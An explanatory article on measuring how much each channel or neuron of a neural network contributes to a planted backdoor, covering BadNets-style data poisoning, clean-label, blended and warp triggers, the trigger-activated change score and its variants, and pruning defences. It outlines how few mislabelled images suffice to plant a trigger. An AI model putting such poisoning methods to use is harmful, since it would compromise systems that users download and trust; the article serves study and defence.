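# Scoring the units of a neural network by their part in a backdoor

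## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to score one unit?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a traffic-sign detector that classified ordinary signs about as well as one trained without a backdoor (89.3% against 90.0%), but labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, which the network labelled a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

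A user who tests such a network on ordinary images finds nothing wrong with it. A researcher who has the trigger can run the same images with and without it and record how much each unit's output changes. That change is the unit's score, and the units with the largest scores are suspected of being part of the backdoor.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

An image classifier is a chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds labelled examples through the chain, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Because the classifier learns its rules for "cat" or "truck" from the examples, it can learn any pattern in them that helps reduce the error, including one that an attacker has added.

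Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training set. They copied a random fraction of the training images, placed the trigger on each copy, changed its label to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants, and trained on the enlarged set. Many attacks use one target class for every input, but one of the BadNets digit classifiers labelled every triggered digit as the next digit up.

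The network learns the trigger because little else in the poisoned examples predicts their labels. If a picture of a truck is labelled "bird", nothing about the truck suggests "bird", but the patch in the corner predicts that label every time. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, put the trigger only on images that really belonged to the target class, so that every label was correct. The attack mostly failed because the network could recognise these images without the trigger. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack worked more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes.

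An attacker who can mislabel the poisoned examples needs very few of them. Turner and colleagues reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 75 poisoned images among 50,000. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition. With about 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of about 600,000, they made the network identify people wearing a particular pair of glasses as one chosen person more than 90% of the time.

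### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two percentages describe a backdoored network from the outside. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class, counting only images that did not belong there to begin with. Write $f$ for the network, $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger applied, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target class. Then, in the definition that Turner and colleagues use,

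$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = t \;\middle|\; y \neq t \,\right].$$

The condition $y \neq t$ matters because an accurate network that ignored the trigger would still correctly put some triggered images in the target class, about a tenth of them if there are ten equally common classes. Without the condition, these images would count as successes for the attacker. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, does not state the condition and defines ASR as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs.

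Even with the condition, an unpoisoned network does not score exactly zero, because it confuses some classes anyway. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that networks trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat". An ASR of 5% after a repair could therefore mean that no backdoor is left, if the attack was meant to turn dogs into cats, or that a good part of one remains, if it was meant to turn trucks into deer.

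### Five ways to trigger or plant a backdoor

The same handful of attacks recurs in experiments on scoring.

- Patch (BadNets): a small fixed pattern, such as a 3×3 square in one corner, replaces the pixels underneath it.
- Blended image (Blend): Chen and colleagues mixed a second picture, for instance of Hello Kitty, faintly into the whole image. With key picture $k$ and a small mixing ratio $\alpha$, the triggered image is $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$.
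- Image warp (WaNet): Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bent every image by the same small, smooth distortion, which moves existing content around and adds none.
- Input-dependent trigger (IAB): Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to draw a different pattern for each image, in such a way that one image's pattern does not normally work on another.
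- Clean-label: Turner and colleagues got round the failure described above by slightly distorting the correctly labelled images before adding the trigger. The distorted images are hard to classify by their content, so the network falls back on the trigger.

The clean-label attack is really a way of planting a backdoor, since the trigger itself can be an ordinary patch.

In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) planted all five attacks in ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was between 93.1% and 94.5%, and ASR was between 97.9% and 100%. The five attacks are nearly interchangeable by these two measures, so any difference between them has to show up inside the network. Zheng and colleagues also group the warp with the input-dependent trigger as "dynamic", because both produce a unique trigger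 for every input. This is only partly true of the warp, since its distortion is fixed and only the effect on the pixels depends on the picture.

### Layers, channels and feature maps

Gu and colleagues attacked a small digit classifier. Its input is a 28×28 grid of grey values from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

The first layer has 16 filters, each a 5×5 grid of weights. A filter slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies each of the 25 pixels under it by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A 5×5 window fits into a 28×28 image at 24×24 positions, so one filter produces a 24×24 grid of numbers. The numbers are called activations, the grid is called a feature map, and the part of the layer that computes it is called a channel. A high activation means, roughly, that the image at that spot resembles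 the pattern in the filter's weights.

Averaging neighbouring values then shrinks each map to 12×12. The second layer has 32 filters, each covering all 16 shrunken maps (16×5×5 = 400 weights). It produces 32 maps of 8×8, which are averaged again to 4×4. The remaining 512 numbers go to a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, each of which combines all of those numbers, using its own weights, into one output. A final linear step converts these outputs into scores for the ten digits, which the network turns into probabilities.

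| Layer | Output for one image | Units to score |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 16 feature maps of 24×24 | 16 channels |
| Second convolutional layer | 32 feature maps of 8×8 | 32 channels |
| Fully connected layer | 512 single numbers | 512 neurons |
| Final classifier | 10 probabilities | – |

A unit is one scored part of the network. This network has 560 units, of which 48 are channels and 512 are neurons. Papers use these terms loosely. For example, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses "pruning a neuron" to mean removing an entire channel. The 512 neurons make up the fully connected layer, also called the latent layer. It is the last layer before the final linear classifier, so whatever a trigger does in earlier layers, it can change the network's answer only by changing the outputs of these neurons.

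The simplest trigger for this network was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where clean digits are always dark. A single pixel lies under the 5×5 window at no more than 25 positions, so at least 551 of the 576 activations in each first-layer map stay unchanged, and the whole backdoor has to work through the rest. Some channels will respond strongly to the pixel and others barely at all. Scoring a channel means reducing its grid of changes to one number, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that.

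### Where the method began

Gu and colleagues compared average activations on clean and triggered images in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detector, which had 256 channels. When they subtracted one average from the other, they found three distinct groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect any of the other neurons. This network gave triggered signs a random wrong label, so the three groups appear to encode the presence of the trigger rather than any one target class.

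Five years after BadNets, Zheng and colleagues defined the trigger-activated change (TAC) as the average change in a unit's activation when a researcher adds the trigger to the same inputs. The BadNets calculation is very close to TAC because, if both of its averages run over the same images, the difference between the averages equals the average of the differences.

In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues saw first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to the trigger, both for the single pixel and for a small pattern of pixels. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign detector. They suggest, but did not test, that this is partly because photographed signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build up its trigger detector over several layers. The evidence also differs, since the digit observation rests on what the filters' weights look like and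 the traffic-sign observation on measured activations.

The paper also multiplied the weights feeding into the three groups by a factor $k$, then retrained the detector's final layers to recognise Swedish traffic signs, as a victim who downloaded it might. With the weights unchanged, the Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. At $k = 100$, the figures were 59.4% and 30.8%. Amplifying the groups made the backdoor do more damage, which is decent evidence that they carry at least part of its effect. But clean accuracy also fell by 15.5 points, which suggests the groups were more active on clean signs than the averages indicated.

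Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a face-recognition network triggered by sunglasses and a speech-recognition network triggered by a burst of noise. Some neurons were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. They called these "backdoor neurons", a term still in use. The term implies that a unit which responds to the trigger also helps to produce the wrong answer, but average activations alone cannot establish that.

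### Scores with the trigger and scores without it

A researcher who planted the backdoor has the trigger and can compute TAC for every unit. Zheng and colleagues proposed TAC for studying backdoors and noted that it cannot serve as a defence, because defenders generally have no access to the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) call it an "oracle metric" in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. An oracle score is one that requires knowledge of the attack.

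Someone who has downloaded a suspicious network knows much less. The defender that Iwahana and colleagues have in mind has the network's weights and a small set of clean images like those in the training data. This defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and must first find out whether there is a backdoor. The defender also has a different aim, which is to remove the backdoor, by switching units off or retraining them, without losing much clean accuracy. This setting is common, as nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start from an already trained network.

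Such a defender needs a proxy score, which ranks the units as the oracle score would but does not use the real trigger. In an early proposal, Liu and colleagues measured the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer on clean images, and suspected the least active channels of being part of the backdoor. This follows from the BadNets account, in which the units that detect the trigger are inactive on clean images. The weakness is that some units are inactive on all images, and activations on clean images don't distinguish them from the units that detect the trigger.

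A proxy can fail by disagreeing with the oracle, and Iwahana and colleagues report that the rankings behind earlier defences often match TAC poorly. A proxy that agrees with the oracle can still pick the wrong units, because knowing the trigger does not reveal which units cause the misclassification. TAC measures how strongly a unit responds to the trigger. A researcher has to separately measure the unit's contribution, which is how much the misclassification depends on that unit.

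## How is a unit's response to the trigger turned into a number?

To compute TAC for a channel, Zheng and colleagues measure the distance between its clean and triggered feature maps. Write $F_k(x)$ for the feature map of channel $k$ on image $x$, $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger, and $D$ for the set of test images. Then

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k(x) - F_k(T(x)) \right\|_2 .$$

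The double bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. A researcher subtracts one map from the other position by position, takes the L2 norm of the result, and averages the norms over all the images. The score is zero only if the trigger leaves the channel unchanged in every image.

Other papers compare averages, maxima or whole distributions, sometimes under the same name, and the choice can change which units come out on top.

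### Three channels with the same TAC

Suppose that three channels each produce a map with only four positions, and that the trigger changes the maps like this:

| Channel | Clean map | Triggered map | L2 norm of the change | Shift in the mean | Change in the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 5) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | (3, 1, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 1, 3) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

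In channel A one position rises by 4, so the L2 norm is $\sqrt{16} = 4$. In B all four positions rise by 2, which gives $\sqrt{4+4+4+4} = 4$. In C two positions rise by 2 and two fall by 2, but squaring removes the signs, so the norm is again 4. TAC therefore gives all three channels the same score. The mean ranks B first, and the maximum ranks A first. Both give C a zero, the same score as a channel that does not respond to the trigger at all.

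Channel A is roughly the response expected from a patch, strong in one place and absent elsewhere. Channel B resembles the response to a faint picture blended into the whole image. Channel C resembles the response to a warp, which only rearranges the image. So the maximum should give its highest scores to units that respond to patches, and the mean to units that respond to triggers spread over the whole image. Only the L2 norm registers a pure rearrangement.

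Measures of the triggers themselves disagree in the same way. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks by how much each one changes the pixels of an image. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel value was 0.81 for the BadNets patch and 0.19 for the blended picture, which makes the patch about four times as large. The sum of all the changes was 13 for the patch and 230 for the blend, which makes the blend about seventeen times as large. The L2 norm also ranks the blend as larger, but by a smaller margin, at 4.9 compared with 2.8 for the patch.

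However, a local change in the pixels can spread as it passes through the network. In the small digit classifier from BadNets, a one-pixel trigger near the middle of the image can affect at most 25 of the 576 positions in a first-layer map (4%), but up to 49 of the 64 positions in a second-layer map (77%), because each second-layer filter covers a wider area of the image. A patch can therefore produce a response like channel A's in an early layer and one like channel B's in a later layer.

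A score of zero for channel C may or may not be a mistake, depending on what the network does with the map next. ResNet-18 averages each map of its last convolutional layer into a single number before the final classifier, so a pure rearrangement of the values there doesn't change the classifier's output, and a score of zero is right. In earlier layers, a rearrangement can matter a great deal. If a filter in the next layer has the weights (−1, 1, −1, 1), its output goes from −4 to 4 when channel C changes.

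### The same name for a signed average

Iwahana and colleagues credit TAC to Zheng and colleagues but define it differently. For a neuron with output $f_i$, their score is

$$\text{TAC}_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \bigl( f_i(T(x)) - f_i(x) \bigr).$$

The score is computed without a norm, so it can be negative. For a channel, the nearest equivalent also averages over the positions of the map, which gives the "shift in the mean" in the table.

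The L2 norm of a single number is its absolute value, so for a single neuron the two definitions differ only in whether they remove the sign before averaging. Suppose a trigger raises a neuron's activation by 3 on half of the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half. Zheng and colleagues' formula gives 3, and Iwahana and colleagues' gives 0. The two scores have the same size only if the trigger never raises the neuron's activation on some images and lowers it on others.

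The BadNets calculation is also the signed kind, since it takes no norm before averaging.

The signed TAC is less sensitive than the unsigned version, but it makes up for this by showing the direction of the trigger's effect. For each class, the final classifier multiplies the output of each latent neuron by a weight and adds up the products. If a neuron has a weight of −0.5 for the target class, the target's score goes up by 1.5 when the trigger lowers the neuron's activation by 3, and down by 1.5 when the trigger raises it by 3. The unsigned TAC is 3 in both cases.

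Iwahana and colleagues use this directly. They collect the signed scores of all the latent neurons into one vector and add it to the latent outputs $h(x)$ of a clean image:

$$f(T(x)) \approx \text{softmax}\bigl( W^\top (h(x) + \text{TAC}) + b \bigr),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the final classifier, and softmax turns class scores into probabilities. This predicts how the network would classify the triggered image without running it. The approximation assumes that the trigger changes the latent outputs by about the same amount on every image. The paper's reason for averaging is that the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons on different inputs. That is plausible for a fixed patch but much less obvious for an attack that draws a new pattern for each image.

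Comparing two triggers also requires the sign. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) computes the signed vector for each of two triggers in a language model and measures the angle between the vectors. Unsigned scores would be identical for two triggers that pushed every neuron by equal amounts in opposite directions.

A common compromise is to average first and then take the absolute value. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, describe this in the pruning step of Neural Cleanse, an early defence. The defence records each neuron's mean activation on clean inputs, $\bar z_c$, and on triggered inputs, $\bar z_b$, and removes neurons in decreasing order of $|\bar z_c - \bar z_b|$ until the backdoor is gone. Neural Cleanse uses a reconstructed trigger, but the arithmetic is the same with the real one. A neuron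 that always falls by 3 now gets the same score as one that always rises by 3, but a neuron that rises by 3 on half of the images and falls by 3 on the other half still scores zero.

### Change in the maximum activation

The L-infinity norm of a map is its largest absolute value. After a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, this is the largest activation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, compared it with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the L2 norm. They planted a backdoor in AlexNet, an older image classifier, using German traffic signs in 43 classes and a small square as the trigger. They then compared the activations of the 128 channels in the last convolutional layer on clean and triggered images. The trigger raised the highest values of all three norms, L-infinity the most.

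The three-channel example predicts this result for a small patch. The paper also has some evidence that the response was still local this deep in the network. Xu and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that count most towards a given class. For triggered images and the target class, the highlighted area lay on the square. They tried only one shape of trigger, so the result supports using the maximum for patches but provides little evidence about blended or warped images.

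The paper takes the norm of each activation map and then compares clean with triggered images, whereas TAC takes the norm of the change in the map. Channel C's map has an L1 norm of 8, an L2 norm of about 4.5 and an L-infinity norm of 3, both before and after the trigger, so comparing any of these norms would miss the channel's response to the trigger.

Xu and colleagues went on to prune the neurons whose L-infinity norm exceeded a threshold. They started at 32.3, the highest activation on clean images, and lowered it step by step:

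| Pruning threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 96.9% | 81.6% |
| 7 | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| 6 | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The first cut reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but the backdoor kept more than half of its original success rate even at a threshold of 6, where clean accuracy had dropped by 5.5 points. This is possibly because the rule considers how active a neuron is, but not how much of that activation the trigger caused. A neuron that is very active on ordinary signs can also exceed the threshold.

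### Dividing by the normal variation

All the scores so far depend on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights for it by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the neuron's TAC ten times as large.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the neuron's clean activations solves this:

$$z_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{triggered}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{clean}}}{s_i^{\,\text{clean}}} .$$

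Suppose the trigger moves one neuron's average activation from 10 to 12 and another's from 0.1 to 0.6. The first has the larger raw change, but if their standard deviations on clean data are 4 and 0.1, the first has moved by half a standard deviation and the second by five. *BadActs* (2024) applies a similar idea to single inputs by estimating the distribution of each neuron's activations on clean data and flagging an input if its activations deviate too far.

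Dividing by a neuron's standard deviation on clean inputs causes a problem, because the most suspicious neurons barely vary on those inputs. The BadNets and *Fine-Pruning* papers found that some of the neurons that respond to the trigger are dormant on clean inputs. A dormant neuron's clean standard deviation is close to zero, so even a negligible response produces an enormous score. Researchers can add a small constant to the denominator, but then the ranking of dormant neurons depends partly on the constant.

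Cohen's $d$, a standard statistical measure, reduces the problem by dividing by a standard deviation pooled from both groups. If a neuron is always 0 on clean images and has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on triggered ones, dividing by the clean standard deviation means dividing by zero. With groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0+1)/2} \approx 0.71$, so $d$ is about 2.8. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), a paper unrelated to backdoors, uses $d$ to measure how far a prompt shifts a model's activations.

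Tajalli and colleagues divide a channel's TAC in the backdoored network by the TAC of the same-numbered channel, with the same trigger, in a clean network trained on the same data. This is meant to cancel the part of the response that any network would show to a large change in the image. A weakness is that the seventh channel, for example, may do quite different jobs in the two networks, and the ratio then compares two unrelated things. In their repeat runs they trained both networks from the same random seed, which should help, but matching channels can still take on different jobs once the networks learn from different data.

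Raw TAC also varied across those repeat runs. Tajalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with four attacks, using five random seeds for each, and recorded the highest TAC in the last convolutional layer. The standard deviation of this maximum across seeds was typically about 17% of its mean, so a difference of that size between two networks is not worth interpreting.

### How far the distributions overlap

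A difference between averages can also miss a change in the shape of a distribution. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on every clean image, and the trigger changes it to 0 on half the images and 4 on the other half. The mean is still 2, but a single activation shows whether the trigger was present.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, compare whole distributions. They divide the range of a neuron's activations into intervals of width 0.1 and count how often the activation falls into each one, with and without the trigger. If $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the clean and triggered shares in interval $j$, two of their measures are

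$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is also 0 for identical distributions but has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if an interval contains responses to clean images but none to triggered ones. The paper also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that is always finite.

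Li and colleagues averaged these measures over the latent layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the BadNets patch, the KL divergence was 0.002 in a clean network and 0.32 in a backdoored one. For the image warp, it was 0.004 in the clean network and 0.27 in the backdoored one. The clean network is a control that rules out the possibility that any network would react this way to these triggers. *UNIT* (2024) used the same control for individual neurons, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs. The distributions for clean and triggered inputs were indistinguishable in the clean network and far apart in the backdoored ones.

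The AUROC is another measure of overlap. For a single unit, it is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered activation is higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 50% means that neither group tends to have higher activations, and values near 0% or 100% mean the unit separates them almost perfectly. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used a version of this for whole layers of a text classifier. For each of six attacks, at least one layer separated clean from triggered texts almost perfectly.

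Overlap measures also have two limitations. The total variation distance is 1 for any two distributions that don't overlap, however far apart they are, so it cannot rank the units that respond most strongly. Overlap measures also ignore which activation belongs to which image or position. For example, channel C contains two 1s and two 3s both before and after the trigger, so the histogram of its activations does not change.

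### Before or after the ReLU

A researcher can record a channel's activations either before the ReLU, when they are still weighted sums, or after it. Zheng and colleagues' formula uses the weighted sums, including any batch normalisation (a rescaling step that usually follows the convolution). Tajalli and colleagues use the activations after the ReLU.

| Weighted sum, clean | Weighted sum, triggered | Change before the ReLU | Change after the ReLU |
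|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The ReLU can shrink a change but never enlarge it, so TAC is never higher after the ReLU than before it. In the first row, the next layer receives zero with and without the trigger, so the change cannot affect the network's output, but a score taken before the ReLU still counts it. Measuring after the ReLU is therefore better for finding units that matter to the output.

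The difference between measuring a neuron's change before and after the ReLU is largest for dormant neurons. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) constructs a simple network with such a neuron. A negative constant keeps the neuron's weighted sum below zero on clean inputs, and only the trigger lifts it above zero. After the ReLU, the neuron's change equals its activation on the triggered input. Before the ReLU, the change also includes the distance from the clean value to zero, so a neuron far below zero on clean inputs gets a higher score.

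The ReLU also affects the signed average. If the trigger changes a unit's map from (−1, 1, −1, 1) to (−3, 3, −3, 3), the mean before the ReLU is zero in both cases. After the ReLU, the maps are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0, 3), so the mean rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

In the second half of each ResNet-18 block, the network adds the block's input to the weighted sum before applying the ReLU. A score taken after the ReLU therefore includes changes that bypassed the channel's own filter. As a result, "TAC in the last layer of ResNet-18" can refer to noticeably different quantities in different papers.

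### Why the same images should appear with and without the trigger

Every image activates units for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Tan and Shokri point out that a triggered image that the network assigns to the target class still has the features of its true class, which clean images of the target class lack. If the target is "bird", comparing triggered trucks with clean birds will therefore pick out units that respond to wheels. Collecting more images does not help, because trucks and birds still differ however many are compared. Iwahana and colleagues give the same reason for using TAC on language models, where the text of a prompt can otherwise mask the effect of the trigger.

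Comparing a unit's activations on inputs with and without the trigger can mislead if the inputs also differ in other ways. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) trained an agent to find a goal in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and compared its neurons' activations when the goal was in view and when the trigger was in view. Some neurons' activations differed clearly, but a neuron that responds only to the goal would also show a difference. Rendering the same scene with and without the trigger would show whether a neuron responds to the trigger itself.

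Comparing clean images with different triggered images is noisier than comparing the same images with and without the trigger, even if both sets contain the same mix of classes. Suppose a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 4 across images, and the trigger raises it by 1 on average. With 100 clean images and 100 different triggered ones, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(16+16)/100} \approx 0.57$, so an increase of 1 is barely distinguishable from chance. With the same 100 images both times, and a correlation of 0.95 between the clean and triggered activations, the standard error falls to $\sqrt{(16+16-2\times 0.95\times 16)/100} \approx 0.13$, and the increase is obvious. Unrelated sets would need about twenty times as many images for the same precision.

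The signed average only requires both sets to contain the same images, in any order, but TAC with a norm requires each triggered image to be paired with its own clean version. Suppose a neuron ignores the trigger and has an activation of 1 on one image and 5 on another. Both changes are 0 when the images are paired correctly, but if the pairs are swapped, both changes have magnitude 4 and the neuron wrongly appears to respond strongly to the trigger.

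Pairing removes the differences between images, but it does not isolate the backdoor's effect. A patch hides what was underneath it, and a blended picture weakens the contrast of the original, so some units change because they have lost part of their normal input. Running the same pairs through a clean network, as Li and colleagues did, gives an estimate of how much of the change comes from this loss. Pairs are harder to match in text. One trigger in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* is a biblical writing style, which means rewriting the whole prompt, so the two versions differ in many words.

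## How are scores combined over inputs and layers, and where is the cut-off?

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 channels, each with a 4×4 map. Running the 10,000 test images through the network with and without the trigger produces about 82 million changes in activation at this layer. To turn these into a list of suspicious channels, a researcher has to combine them over positions, images and classes, put scores from different layers on a common scale, and choose a cut-off score.

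### Positions and inputs

TAC takes the norm of the change over each map's positions before it averages over the images. Reversing the order changes the score if the trigger moves between images. Suppose a sticker appears in a different place in every photograph, and a channel's activation rises by 4 at whichever of its 16 positions covers the sticker. The norm is 4 for every image, so TAC is 4. If the researcher averages the maps over many images first, the average rise is 0.25 at every position, and its norm is only 1.

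*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also combines positions first, but keeps only the largest weighted sum in each map, so each image gives one number per channel, wherever the sticker is.

The order also matters when combining images. Here are three units and the shifts that a trigger causes in them on four inputs:

| Unit | Shifts | Mean absolute shift | Absolute mean shift | Median absolute shift |
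|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| R | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the signs before averaging gives all three units the same score. Averaging first misses Q, and taking the median misses R. Missing R is a mistake if it responded only once because it belongs to a backdoor that works on a single class, but not if that one input was odd. The median is no help in separating these cases, because anything that happens on fewer than half of the inputs doesn't show up in it.

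The mean absolute shift has a different weakness, because noise raises it. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, score units to shrink networks, not to find backdoors. They point out that if a quantity is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. This helps them, because the spread of their score turned out to be informative. In TAC, a unit that the trigger pushes up and down at random will therefore never score zero, however many images the researcher uses.

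*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) counts inputs instead of averaging shifts. Its units are the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as features of which only a few are active at once. A feature counts as active on an input if its value is above that feature's 95th percentile. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, multiplied by one minus the false positive rate, so it is high for features that are active on most triggered inputs and few others. A perfect feature is meant to score 1, but every feature is active on 5% of the inputs by construction, so this is possible only if about 5% of the inputs carry the trigger. If half of them do, recall cannot exceed 10%, and the best possible score is 0.18.

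### How many inputs a ranking needs

A score computed from $n$ images is an estimate. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a unit's change from image to image, the standard error of its average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Unit R has a score of 3. For its absolute shifts, $s$ is 6 and $n$ is 4, so the standard error is 3. Unit P has the same score and a standard error of zero.

To rank two units, we need the gap between their scores to be clearly larger than the error in that gap, say twice as large. If $\Delta$ is the gap and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the image-by-image difference between the units, this takes about $(2s_d/\Delta)^2$ images. With $s_d = 1.4$, a gap of 2 takes two images, a gap of 0.2 takes about 200, and a gap of 0.02 takes nearly 20,000, more than the whole CIFAR-10 test set. A few units that respond very strongly will stand out after a handful of images,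 but the order in the middle of the ranking may never settle. This fits a result in the conference slides for *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, where a score based on clean images located the backdoor neurons with ten samples.

The standard error covers only the variation that comes from sampling images at random. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) notes that scores computed from data depend on which reference samples a researcher uses, and if those are the wrong kind of image, adding more of them does not help. More images also do not reduce the variation that Tajalli and colleagues found between training runs.

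### Averaging over source classes

Some backdoors affect different classes in different ways. For example, one BadNets classifier turns every triggered digit into the next one up. If one of its latent neurons supports the answer "3", the trigger should raise that neuron's activation on 2s, which have to become 3s, and lower it on 3s, which have to become 4s. If these shifts are 9 and −9 and the trigger causes no shift on the other eight digits, the signed average over all ten digits is 0 and the mean absolute shift is 1.8. Scoring each class separately and keeping the largest result gives 9.

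The same approach finds units that serve a backdoor with only one source class. Averaging over ten equally common classes would shrink such a unit's score to a tenth. But each class has only a tenth of the images, so the standard errors are about three times as large, and the largest of ten noisy averages tends to be too high. If some classes are much more common than others, the researcher also has to choose between weighting images equally and weighting classes equally.

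ASR excludes images from the target class, but Zheng and colleagues average TAC over test samples without excluding them. This probably matters little with ten classes, but with two classes it could affect half of the average.

### Why raw scores from different layers are not comparable

If every position of an $H \times W$ map changes by $c$, the L2 norm of the change is $c\sqrt{HW}$. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the maps shrink from 32×32 in the first layer to 4×4 in the last, so the same change per position scores eight times as much in the first layer. An obvious remedy is to divide by $\sqrt{HW}$, but this creates the opposite problem for local changes:

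| Change | Score on a 32×32 map | Score on a 4×4 map |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ at every position | $32c$ | $4c$ |
| $c$ at every position, divided by $\sqrt{HW}$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| $c$ at one position | $c$ | $c$ |
| $c$ at one position, divided by $\sqrt{HW}$ | $c/32$ | $c/4$ |

The maximum change is $c$ in all of these cases, but no correction for map size can account for activations being larger in some layers than in others.

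Molchanov and colleagues tested how well raw scores rank channels across layers in VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 channels that they had adapted to recognise bird species. They removed each channel in turn, recorded the change in the network's error, and compared the resulting ranking with those from several scores that take less computation. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Their score, which multiplies a channel's activation by the gradient of the error, had an average correlation of 0.73 within single layers but only 0.14 when they ranked all layers together. They then divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, and the correlation across layers rose to 0.73. For another of the scores, a channel's mean activation, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.64.

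Rescaling does not always help. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it lowered the correlation for a score based on weight size from 0.67 to 0.44, presumably because the differences between layers were informative. This rescaling also depends on the width of the layer. If all channels in a layer respond equally, each scores 0.125 in a layer of 64 channels and 0.044 in a layer of 512.

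It's also hard to predict which layers a raw ranking will favour. In VGG-16, the weight score favoured the first layers and mean activation favoured the middle ones. In *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020), by contrast, weight-based scores were much lower for filters in the first stage than for deeper ones, so a single ranking of the whole network would have pruned the first-stage filters first.

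A researcher can also standardise scores within each layer, by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, or keep only each unit's rank within its layer. Both methods hide whether the layer as a whole responds to the trigger. For example, if one layer has scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 and another has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the top unit in each ranks first and is 1.7 standard deviations above its layer's mean. Yet even the weakest unit in the first layer responds more than ten times as strongly as the top unit in the second.

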